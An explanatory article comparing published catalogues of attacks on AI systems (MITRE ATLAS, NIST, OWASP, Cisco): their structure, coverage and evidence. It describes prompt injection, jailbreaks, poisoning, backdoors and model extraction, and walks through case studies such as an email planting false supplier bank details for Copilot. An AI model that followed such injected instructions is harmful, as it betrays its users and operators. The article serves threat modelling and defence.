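# Catalogues of attacks on AI systems: how they are structured, what they cover and what evidence supports them

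## What is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and which ones are in use?

A catalogue of attacks on AI systems is a published, structured list of ways to make such systems misbehave, give away information or stop working. The best known are ATLAS, a list of the steps attackers take, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE; a taxonomy of attack classes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the Top 10 lists of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security practitioners; and a framework that the networking company Cisco released in December 2025.

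Security teams use catalogues mostly for threat modelling, which means writing down who might attack a system, how they could do it and what damage would result. Suppose a shop gives its staff an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. From what it knows about its own business, the shop can identify likely attackers (a fraudster, a competitor, an angry former employee) and the possible damage (stolen money, leaked addresses). Working out how they could attack is harder, because there are many ways to fool a language model and they are not obvious even to an experienced network security specialist. A catalogue lists such methods, so the team can rule out those that cannot apply to its assistant and test the rest. In a leaflet on ATLAS, MITRE (2023) includes threat assessment and internal red teaming, in which an organisation stages attacks on its own systems, among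 the catalogue's intended uses.

No catalogue can determine how much risk the shop should accept. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, gives no advice on this because the answer depends on the organisation and the use.

### Four things that people call frameworks

The word "framework" causes a good deal of confusion in this field, because people apply it to at least four kinds of document.

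Threat-modelling methods complement catalogues by giving the analyst a routine for finding threats. The classic example is STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. The analyst checks each part of a system for six kinds of threat, whose initials make up the name: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, applies a similar routine to AI agents by dividing the system into seven layers. Using STRIDE, the shop's team would consider whether an outsider could tamper with what the assistant reads. They would then look in a catalogue for known ways of doing it.

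Governance frameworks, such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023), deal with how an organisation manages risk, including who is responsible, what to measure and when to act. The NIST framework is easy to confuse with NIST's attack taxonomy, but a company could follow the framework without reading a description of any attack. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, notes that guidelines on risk management and secure development generally leave out specific attack methods.

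Incident databases record things that happened. The largest one described in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) is the AI Incident Database, which had 1,366 distinct incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, as of March 2026. This total is not a count of attacks, because it includes incidents that need no attacker, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a face recognition system contributing to a wrongful arrest. The related AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses rather than events, and Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website.

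These categories overlap. ATLAS contains case studies, so it is partly a record of events. Krawczyk and colleagues group AVID with best-practice guides in one passage and treat it as a database of vulnerabilities in the next.

### The attacks themselves

Six classes of attack come up again and again. The definitions below follow Vassilev and colleagues, with some homelier examples added.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model, without changing the model itself, to cause a wrong answer. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. The standard example is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign.

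Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker adds bad examples to the training data, or tampers with the model directly, so that it learns the wrong thing. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to teach its filter that their later messages were harmless. In the same year, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Both systems kept learning from new input after release, so outsiders could influence their training. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. In a backdoor attack, which is a kind of poisoning, the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch added to a picture.

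Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. For example, a rival could send thousands of queries to a paid service that values houses from photographs, then train its own model on the answers. The copy only needs to do the same task about as well. Extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who knows how a model works inside can attack it more effectively.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, an attacker who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns that the neighbour has the disease. One common version of the attack works because training lowers a model's error on the examples it learns from. If the error on the neighbour's record is below a threshold, typically the average error on training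 examples, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Model inversion uses a model to infer what its training data looked like. For example, an attacker might probe a face recognition system that opens an office door and produce a picture that resembles a given employee. The picture is a likeness of the class the model has learned (here, that employee) rather than a copy of any one photograph.

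Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user or operator. It works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions in as a user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in material the model will process. For example, a customer's email to the shop might contain a line telling the assistant to approve a large refund. A jailbreak is a direct attack that gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to block.

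There are more types of attack than these six. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe eleven major types, including energy-latency attacks, which make a system use more computing power, and Rowhammer, which exploits a physical weakness in memory chips.

### From ATT&CK to ATLAS, and after

Most of the vocabulary for describing an attack step by step comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer networks. It has four levels, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* illustrates them all with the theft of passwords:

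- A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting hold of passwords.
- A technique is a general method of reaching that goal, such as copying stored passwords off a machine.
- A sub-technique is a more specific variant, such as copying them from one particular protected store in Windows.
- A procedure is the particular way an attacker carried out a technique in one attack, such as using the scripting tool PowerShell to read passwords out of the memory of a named Windows process.

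The same levels fit attacks on AI. Poisoning training data is a technique; the flood of emails at Gmail was a procedure.

MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders already inside Windows networks, and released it in 2015, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. It draws mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports. By March 2020, MITRE was presenting the ATT&CK method as a way to build similar knowledge bases for new domains (MITRE, 2020), and machine learning soon became one.

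The result was the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. A draft description from the previous month, *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), gives the goal as putting attacks on machine learning into an ATT&CK-style framework so that security analysts could orient themselves to these threats. In *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft said it had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine learning systems over the previous four years. Borrowing ATT&CK's format made sense because the analysts already knew how to read it. Dark Reading cited a survey in which more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security response programmes.

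MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021, with its own website. The release contained 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Fourteen of the tactics came directly from ATT&CK, so ATLAS initially described an attack on a model largely as an ordinary intrusion with some unfamiliar steps.

The other three catalogues, from NIST, OWASP and Cisco, have different origins. NIST's grew out of the academic literature. Its first final edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), appeared in January 2024, and the current edition followed in March 2025. OWASP had long published a Top 10 of security risks for web applications, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that OWASP's newer list does the same for applications built on large language models. The latest edition is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP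 GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and the project has a separate list for AI agents. Cisco's was the last of these catalogues to be introduced. Chang, Saade and colleagues, in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), justify it by arguing that each existing catalogue covers only part of the problem.

| Catalogue | Publisher | Edition | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres | Launched June 2021, with continuing updates | Security analysts, and people who develop or deploy AI, according to MITRE |
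| Adversarial Machine Learning | NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce | March 2025 | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, according to Vassilev and colleagues |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open community | August 2026 | Developers, architects, security teams and their chiefs, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project |
| Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | Cisco, a commercial vendor | December 2025 | Developers, users, business managers, security staff and compliance staff, according to Chang and colleagues |

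Some of these publishers have something to sell, or sponsors who do. Cisco hosts its taxonomy, the *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, on the website of its security product AI Defense. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced its new list together with four new corporate sponsors. These interests are a reason to be careful with comparisons that a publisher draws up itself, though they don't make the entries wrong. For example, Chang and colleagues grade five sets of frameworks on seven dimensions, and only Cisco's own gets a "yes" on all seven.

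### Where the catalogues differ

They differ in what they cover, in how finely they divide it, and in the evidence behind each entry.

Coverage varies partly by design. Vassilev and colleagues leave out conventional attacks on the computers that run an AI system, which they regard as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. OWASP's list covers only language-model applications, while Cisco adds 25 categories of harmful content to its list of attacks. Other gaps seem unplanned and can be hard to pin down. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their eleven types against the NIST taxonomy and found no counterpart for what they call adversarial fine-tuning. However, the NIST text does define "fine-tuning circumvention", meaning further training that removes a model's refusals and other safeguards, but has no entry for it in the index.

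The catalogues differ in how finely they divide attacks such as poisoning. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that "data and model poisoning" is one of ten items in the 2026 OWASP list. Kiribuchi and colleagues treat data poisoning and model poisoning as separate classes, and match data poisoning alone to five NIST entries. They also criticise NIST for giving model poisoning three different numbers, depending on the type of system and the attacker's aim. Cisco's catalogue lists 112 sub-techniques across all attacks. It does not go on to list every procedure, because Chang and colleagues consider procedures too numerous and too quick to change to be worth listing in full. A longer list may therefore cover more attacks, or only divide the same ones more finely.

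The catalogues rest on very different kinds of evidence. MITRE draws ATLAS from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. For NIST's catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues relied on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. OWASP credits hundreds of experts and says that thousands of real incidents informed its 2026 edition. Cisco set out to anticipate emerging risks as well as record existing ones. One ATLAS case study, for example, concerns an attack on a face recognition system at a foreign tax authority that caused losses of more than $77 million. NIST's entry for targeted poisoning, in which the attacker makes a model err on a few chosen inputs, rests largely on techniques that researchers had tried only on image datasets.

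## How does MITRE ATLAS organise attacks?

MITRE presents ATLAS as a table, which it calls the matrix. Each column is a tactic, meaning one of the attacker's goals, and lists the techniques that serve it. The columns run from left to right, roughly from an attacker's first research on a target to the damage at the end. MITRE also publishes the contents as a data file, which makes the structure of ATLAS easier to see.

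### Entries and their identifiers

In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, identifiers start with AML, for adversarial machine learning. The letters that follow show the kind of entry: TA for a tactic, T for a technique, M for a mitigation and CS for a case study. A sub-technique takes the number of its parent technique and adds three digits. For example, AML.T0002 is the technique Acquire Public AI Artifacts, and AML.T0002.000 and AML.T0002.001 are its sub-techniques for datasets and models. ("AI artifacts" is MITRE's term for things like model files, training data and configuration files.)

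Quoting a technique's number is useful because its name can change. In September 2025, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, according to its *Updates* (2025). Someone who looks up the old name from an earlier security report will not find it in the current matrix.

The entry for AML.T0002, for example, explains what attackers look for in public sources and why. With the right artifacts, they can build a proxy model, a stand-in for the target on which they can practise. The entry links to a separate technique for building one, Create Proxy AI Model, so a reader can follow an attack from one technique to the next. It also lists the kinds of system the technique applies to (predictive, generative and agentic AI) and grades the technique's maturity, meaning how strong the evidence is that it works.

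Some ATLAS techniques refer to a technique in ATT&CK, but the two entries can differ. For example, Search Open Technical Databases refers to an ATT&CK technique of the same name. In ATT&CK, the databases hold such things as domain registrations and digital certificates. In ATLAS, the attacker searches journals, pre-print repositories and technical blogs, where a company's researchers may have described the model the attacker wants to fool.

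A technique can belong to several tactics, so a count of the matrix's cells includes some techniques more than once. Evade AI Model, for example, appears under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact, because an attacker might fool a model to get past a face recognition check, to slip malware past a detector, or to cause harm through the wrong answer itself.

Mitigations are defensive measures, such as limiting how many queries a user can send to a model. Each links to the techniques it is meant to counter, so a team that has worked out which techniques threaten its system can look up possible defences. MITRE's counts for 2021 include no mitigations, but by September 2025 there were 26.

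### Fourteen tactics from ATT&CK and two new ones

Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, and all but two have a counterpart in ATT&CK.

| Tactic | The attacker's goal | ATT&CK counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target's AI in order to plan an attack | TA0043 |
| Resource Development | Obtain what the attack needs, such as accounts, servers or AI artifacts | TA0042 |
| Initial Access | Get into the AI system | TA0001 |
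| AI Model Access | Gain some level of access to the model itself | None |
| Execution | Run malicious code | TA0002 |
| Persistence | Keep access after restarts or password changes | TA0003 |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | TA0004 |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by AI-based security software | TA0005 |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | TA0006 |
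| Discovery | Find out what the AI environment contains | TA0007 |
| Lateral Movement | Move from one part of the environment to another | TA0008 |
| Collection | Gather AI artifacts and other useful information | TA0009 |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare an attack and tailor it to the target model | None |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems and control them | TA0011 |
| Exfiltration | Get stolen data out | TA0010 |
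| Impact | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy AI systems and data | TA0040 |

It makes sense for ATLAS to borrow so much from ATT&CK because most models run inside ordinary computer systems. An attacker who wants to copy a bank's fraud detector, for example, may first have to steal an employee's password and find the right server. ATT&CK already covers both steps, neither of which involves machine learning.

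MITRE has adapted some of the borrowed tactics more than others. Its description of Lateral Movement lists model registries, experiment trackers and training pipelines as places an intruder might go next, while its description of Credential Access is about stolen passwords and does not mention AI.

AI Model Access is separate because an attacker can reach a model without breaking into anything. In an ordinary intrusion, access usually means getting into someone else's network. A model may be open to any customer through an API (an interface through which programs send it requests) or through a product that anyone can use. MITRE's definition ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where the system collects its data, such as a street in a camera's view. An attacker who knows the internals can calculate which small change to a picture will fool the model,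 while one with only an API has to try different inputs and study the outputs.

AI Attack Staging covers preparation aimed at a particular model, such as training a proxy model, poisoning the target or crafting inputs to fool it. MITRE notes that some of this work is difficult to mitigate because attackers can do it offline. If they build and test everything on their own machines, the victim's logs will contain no sign of the attack until the finished input arrives.

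MITRE has changed the borrowed tactics since ATLAS launched in 2021. The creation dates in the 2026.07 file suggest that in January 2022 it replaced ten of them with versions written for AI, then added the other four between October 2023 and October 2025. It added Lateral Movement last, which explains why ATLAS had only 15 tactics in September 2025.

ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into two tactics in its April 2026 release (MITRE's *Updates*, 2026), while ATLAS still has one. Analysts who use both catalogues now have to match the single ATLAS tactic to the two in ATT&CK.

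### A case study, step by step

An ATLAS case study begins with a summary and a few fixed fields, including the attacker, the target, the date and whether the attack was an incident or an exercise. It then lists the steps of the attack in order. Each step has a tactic, a technique and a procedure written in free text.

Case study AML.CS0010, Microsoft Azure Service Disruption, is short and mixes ordinary hacking with an attack on a model. Microsoft's red team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. MITRE divides what the team did into eight steps:

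1. Reconnaissance, using Search Open Technical Databases. The team gathered information about the model it planned to attack.
2. Initial Access, using Valid Accounts. It entered the network with a working account.
3. Collection, using AI Artifact Collection. It found the model file and the training data it needed.
4. Exfiltration, using Exfiltration via Cyber Means. It took the model and the data out of the network.
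5. AI Attack Staging, using White-Box Optimization. "White-box" means that the attacker can see inside the model. The team now had its own copy, so it could craft inputs offline that the model would get wrong.
6. AI Model Access, using AI Model Inference API Access. It reached the live model through an exposed API.
7. AI Attack Staging, using Verify Attack. It sent the crafted inputs to the live model to check that they worked there too.
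8. Impact, using Evade AI Model. It sent the inputs again, this time as the actual attack, and achieved its goal.

Five of the eight steps fall under tactics that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK. One practical reason to keep these ordinary steps in the catalogue is that a defender might have stopped this attack at step 2 with a stronger login check, or at step 4 with an alert on unusual downloads, without knowing anything about adversarial inputs.

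The sequence also doesn't follow the columns of the matrix. The team reached the live model only after it had stolen a copy, and it returned to AI Attack Staging after a step under another tactic. An analyst can use the matrix to identify possible steps, but not to predict their order.

The procedure text is the weak part of this case study. For step 4, MITRE writes only that the team took the model and data "via traditional means", which is too vague to build an alarm from. Other case studies are much more specific. In AML.CS0026, researchers from the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on its user's emails to answer questions. They sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier and instructions for Copilot to use that email and ignore its other sources. A user who asked Copilot for the supplier's details before making a payment would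 see the attacker's bank details instead.

MITRE reprints the full text of that email and colours each part by technique. A single message can therefore use several techniques, so the steps in a case study need not be separate actions.

Case studies also supply evidence for the rest of the catalogue. Technique pages have shown examples from the steps of case studies since the release that MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) describes, so a reader can look up the attacks that used a technique as well as the techniques used in an attack. Some case studies also link to outside databases. For example, AML.CS0030, about criminals who used stolen credentials to access cloud-hosted language models, links to entry 898 in the AI Incident Database.

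### How big is ATLAS?

The answer depends on the release and on what one counts.

| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 2.2.0 | October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 70 | 57 |

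The figures for 2021 and September 2025 are MITRE's own, and the launch figures come from its *June 2021* (2021) release note. The November 2025 row comes from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, which cites MITRE's changelog. The last row is less reliable. Its figure of 101 techniques, for release 2026.05, comes from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of MITRE's data. The figure of 57 case studies comes from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), an August 2026 article by the security training body EC-Council, and the number of sub-techniques is an estimate.

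EC-Council also reports 170 techniques, compared with AICSR's 101, probably because its number includes sub-techniques. MITRE keeps techniques and sub-techniques in a single list, according to its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, and the 2026.07 file gives both the type "technique", so counting objects of that type produces the larger figure. That would mean there are 69 sub-techniques, a plausible increase from 56 in November 2025.

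The difference affects claims about growth. The launch release had 30 entries on the smaller count and 47 on the larger. Comparing 30 techniques in 2021 with 170 in 2026 mixes the two counts and overstates growth as almost sixfold. On either count used consistently, ATLAS has grown about three and a half times.

Release 2026.07 came after those counts and includes a case study with changes dated 31 July 2026. The release's header lists a version number and dates but no totals, so finding the exact number of techniques or case studies requires counting the entries.

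MITRE took more than four years to expand ATLAS from 30 techniques to 66, then added another 35 in about eight months. New technology accounts for part of the change. In November 2023, MITRE announced a generative AI update, developed with Microsoft, that included case studies from that year. One concerned MathGPT, an app that used the language model GPT-3 to answer maths questions. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the app's GPT-3 key and run up charges on its account. The September 2025 release added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques for AI agents and the services they use.

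However, some of the growth may come from having more contributors or from splitting the same attacks into finer categories, so the table is poor evidence that attackers have become three times as inventive.

### Who writes the entries?

MITRE accepts outside proposals for ATLAS techniques, mitigations and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new submission workflows meant to make this easier. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), a MITRE research centre with corporate members, started the Secure AI project in 2024 so that those members could help strengthen ATLAS. The 16 contributors to the latest phase include five banks, several security vendors, Microsoft and a hospital company. By the end of that phase in April 2026, the project had helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over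 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies.

The same team moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Updates had been irregular, with MITRE listing three for 2024 and five for the first ten months of 2025. Release names now show the year and month, as in 2026.05. Cunningham and Dotter also mention a first Rapid Response Report, for which MITRE set up a faster way to analyse new attacks on AI. Speed matters because the catalogue is of little help to defenders facing a technique it doesn't yet include.

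Less is public about how MITRE decides what to accept. When someone uploads a case study file, the ATLAS website automatically checks it against a schema, which specifies the fields a record must contain. This check catches missing fields but doesn't verify that the attack happened as described. MITRE's own team makes the final decision, and Cunningham and Dotter don't say what criteria it uses.

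ATT&CK's rules are more explicit about references. MITRE asks anyone who submits an example of an attacker group or a piece of malicious software to provide at least one publicly available reference, and gives priority to items with clear public reporting. Some ATLAS case studies have no references, including AML.CS0033, in which a red team at the identity verification company iProov fooled face recognition on mobile devices with a swapped face.

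Open contribution also means that what ATLAS contains depends partly on who contributes. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, helped MITRE write the agent techniques of September 2025, and its researchers carried out the attacks in at least two case studies. People who find new attacks are well placed to describe them, but an area without an active contributor may look safer in ATLAS than it is.

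### What ATT&CK has that ATLAS lacks

ATLAS differs most in structure from its parent, ATT&CK, in how it records attackers. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, version 20 of ATT&CK contains 182 groups (sets of attackers that analysts track under one name), 971 pieces of software (the tools and malware attackers use) and 61 campaigns (series of intrusions over a particular period). The Enterprise part of ATT&CK, which covers ordinary business networks, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

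ATT&CK links these groups, tools and campaigns to techniques. A hospital worried about a particular criminal gang can look the gang up, see which techniques it has used and check its defences against those first. ATLAS has no separate entries for groups, software or campaigns. The nearest equivalent is the attacker's name, which appears only as a line of text in a case study.

The reason may be that the case studies would supply few groups to list. In the 13 consecutive records from AML.CS0025 to AML.CS0037, nine of the attackers are researchers or security companies and three are unknown. The only named criminal group is ProKYC, which sells a deepfake tool for getting past identity checks. These records are a small part of the catalogue and may not be typical.

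An advantage of ATLAS case studies over ATT&CK's links is that they show the order of the steps in an attack and what each step made possible. For example, the Azure team stole a model so that it could practise on it. A group's page in ATT&CK lists the techniques the group has used, but not their order.

MITRE describes the techniques in ATLAS and ATT&CK as complementary, and an analyst may well need both catalogues for one attack. The overlap is growing, because version 20 of ATT&CK includes AI-focused techniques and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE also publishes ATLAS in two forms that make it easier to use the catalogues together. One is STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats, and the other lets analysts browse and annotate ATLAS with a version of ATT&CK's Navigator tool.

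## How do NIST, OWASP and Cisco organise the same attacks?

ATLAS divides an attack into steps, while NIST, OWASP and Cisco mostly treat it as a whole. NIST groups attacks by the attacker's goal, OWASP ranks ten risks, and Cisco uses a hierarchy that resembles ATLAS's but also covers harmful content.

### NIST: what the attacker wants and can control

Vassilev and colleagues first divide AI into two kinds. Predictive AI assigns a label or number to an input, as a spam filter does, and generative AI produces new content, such as text or images. Each has its own half of the taxonomy because some attacks work on only one of them. Prompt injection, for example, needs a model that follows written instructions, and a spam filter doesn't follow instructions. Data poisoning and model extraction apply to both.

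Within each half, the taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge.

The stage is either training or deployment, when the finished model is in use. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and the privacy attacks happen during deployment.

The objective is the property of the system that the attacker wants to break:

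- Availability breakdown means that other people can no longer get timely and reliable use of the system.
- Integrity violation means that the system produces the outputs the attacker wants instead of doing its job.
- Privacy compromise means that the system gives away restricted information, such as its training data or the design of the model.
- Misuse enablement, which applies only to generative AI, means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Jailbreaks belong here.

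"Privacy" has an unusually wide meaning in this list. Stealing a company's secret model counts as a privacy compromise, even if the theft reveals nothing about any person. Vassilev and colleagues note that conventional security taxonomies more often use "confidentiality", but that researchers in this field tend to use "privacy" for both.

Capabilities are what the attacker can control or reach. The four for generative AI are controlling some of the training data, changing the model itself, sending it queries, and altering documents or web pages that it will read. The last, called resource control, makes indirect prompt injection possible. For example, a fraudster who can get a document into a company's files could use it to attack the company's assistant without having an account on it.

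For predictive AI there are six attacker capabilities, including control of the source code and of the inputs the deployed model receives. One, "label limit", is really a restriction. It describes an attacker who can add training examples but can't choose their labels, like someone who uploads pictures to a site whose staff label them.

These details help a team rule attacks out. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker has to plant a trigger in the training data and later put the same trigger in an input. Someone who can only query the finished model can't change its training data.

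The attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete in white-box attacks to little or none in black-box attacks, with gray-box attacks in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box attacks are mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case.

Model extraction, the copying of a model through queries, has the identifier NISTAML.031, in which "03" stands for privacy compromise. The taxonomy places it as follows:

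| Dimension | Where model extraction falls |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive AI in the index, though the text also describes extraction from generative models |
| Stage | Deployment |
| Objective | Privacy compromise, aimed at the model rather than its training data |
| Capability | Query access |
| Knowledge | Usually black-box at the start |

The entry is a short review of research that describes three ways to extract a model. An attacker can choose queries that let them calculate the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) by algebra, or use a learning algorithm to pick the most informative queries. The third way uses side channels, which are physical traces such as the electromagnetic signals a chip gives off while it runs the model. Picking up those signals takes more than query access, so one entry can cover attacks that need quite different capabilities.

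Vassilev and colleagues also cite work by Jagielski and colleagues, who showed that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent one is prohibitively hard to compute in general. A less faithful copy is often enough for attackers, and Tramèr and colleagues had already stolen several kinds of model from online services. Limiting the number of queries helps, but well-resourced attackers can get around it. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can learn about a single training record, doesn't protect against extraction because it protects the training data, not the model.

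### Where the NIST numbering breaks down

NIST's index repeats some entries because one attack can serve several objectives. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and the "01" suggests an attack on availability. The index also lists it under integrity and privacy with the same number, so a reader can't rely on the number to find the attacker's objective. Model poisoning, by contrast, has the three numbers that Kiribuchi and colleagues criticise.

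The index also has a fifth heading, Supply Chain Attacks, alongside the four objectives. A supply chain is a route into a system, and an attacker who offers a tampered model for download may have any of the four objectives.

The generative half of the index omits model extraction, even though, according to the text, Carlini and colleagues extracted part of the internal structure of commercial language models. In June 2025, NIST reported on the publication page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues that the first page of the index contained an error, which it may correct in a later revision. The generative privacy entries are on the second page, so this omission is probably a separate problem.

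None of this makes the descriptions of the attacks less useful, and the taxonomy isn't presented as complete. It covers common classes of attack in a field that, by the authors' count, had produced more than 11,354 papers on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

### OWASP: ten risks in order

OWASP's list for language-model applications is much shorter and has a different purpose, which is to show developers the ten risks to deal with first. Each entry describes a risk, gives scenarios in which it could cause harm and recommends countermeasures. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the previous edition, lists possible results including biased answers, access to functions that the attacker shouldn't have and commands run on connected systems.

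*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the web security software vendor Invicti, is probably the fullest public summary of the 2026 entries outside OWASP's own document. The last column of this table sorts the entries into attacks, weaknesses and consequences by what each mainly describes, although OWASP doesn't sort them this way.

| 2026 entry | What it covers | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including instructions hidden in images, audio or video | An attack |
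| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | The release of private or confidential information | A consequence |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | A model with more tools or permissions than is safe | A weakness |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | Reliance on outside models, data or software that may not be trustworthy | A weakness |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with training data or the model, including through fine-tuning | An attack |
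| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Requests that cost the attacker almost nothing and the operator a great deal | A consequence |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Confident wrong answers, including those that lead other software to take a wrong action | A consequence |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Disclosure of text that the model sees but the user normally doesn't, such as the developer's instructions and descriptions of tools | A consequence |
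| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical index that a system uses to find relevant documents | A weakness |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Software that uses the model's output without checking it | A weakness |

Some of these labels are debatable. Even LLM01 isn't always an attack, because it can include input from legitimate users, according to the definition reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For example, a job applicant could accidentally trigger a prompt injection by pasting in a document that contains instructions.

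This mixture makes the entries overlap, so a single incident can fall under several of them. If an attacker tricks an assistant into emailing its user's files to a stranger, the attack is prompt injection, the weakness is excessive agency and the result is the disclosure of sensitive information.

The mixture has advantages for developers, though. No one can stop strangers from writing malicious emails, but the shop can require approval before its assistant issues refunds. The entry for Excessive Agency draws the developer's attention to that safeguard. For Unbounded Consumption, Invicti reports that OWASP recommends spending caps and limits based on how much text the model processes, since capping the number of requests helps little when a single request can be very expensive. For Hidden Context Exposure, the advice is to assume that attackers can discover the hidden text and to keep secrets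 out of it.

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the numbers change between editions. The ranking comes mainly from a vote by practitioners, with some weight given to incident data. LLM03 was Supply Chain in 2025 and is Excessive Agency in 2026. LLM07 was System Prompt Leakage and is now Misinformation. System Prompt Leakage has moved to LLM08, with a new name and a wider scope. "LLM07" in a security report that gives no year could therefore refer to either of two unrelated risks.

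OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Invicti distinguishes the two lists by whether the model is a component or an actor. The shop's assistant is a component if it only drafts replies for an employee to send, and an actor if it uses tools, remembers earlier conversations and issues refunds itself. Risks on the agentic list include hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools and poisoning its memory.

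The boundary between the two lists isn't very sharp, because Excessive Agency remains on the first with a reference to the second. A company with an agent needs both, since each probably covers some of its problems.

### Cisco: attacks and harmful content together

Chang and colleagues arrange Cisco's framework in four levels: 19 objectives, 40 techniques, 112 sub-techniques, and procedures, which they choose not to list. For example, the objective Goal Hijacking (OB-001) includes the technique Indirect Prompt Injection (AITech-1.2), which has a sub-technique in which the attacker disguises the instruction (AISubtech-1.2.2).

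Chang and colleagues give a definition, a list of methods and an example for each sub-technique they describe in full. In Trusted Agent Spoofing, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's real database tool and gives it a higher priority. AI agents that try to query the database call the attacker's tool instead.

Cisco's objectives resemble the tactics in ATLAS, except that they are meant to be the attacker's ultimate goals rather than the goals of single steps. Several are not really goals. The Jailbreak objective has only one technique, also called Jailbreak. Multi-Modal / Cross-Modal Risks groups attacks by the type of input, and Supply Chain Compromise is a route of attack, as it is in NIST's index.

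Cisco also gives each technique a single objective, whereas ATLAS can put a technique under several tactics. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. Detection Evasion, for example, is listed under Supply Chain Compromise, although it can help with nearly every other objective. A team researching how an attacker might hide a data theft could easily miss the technique there.

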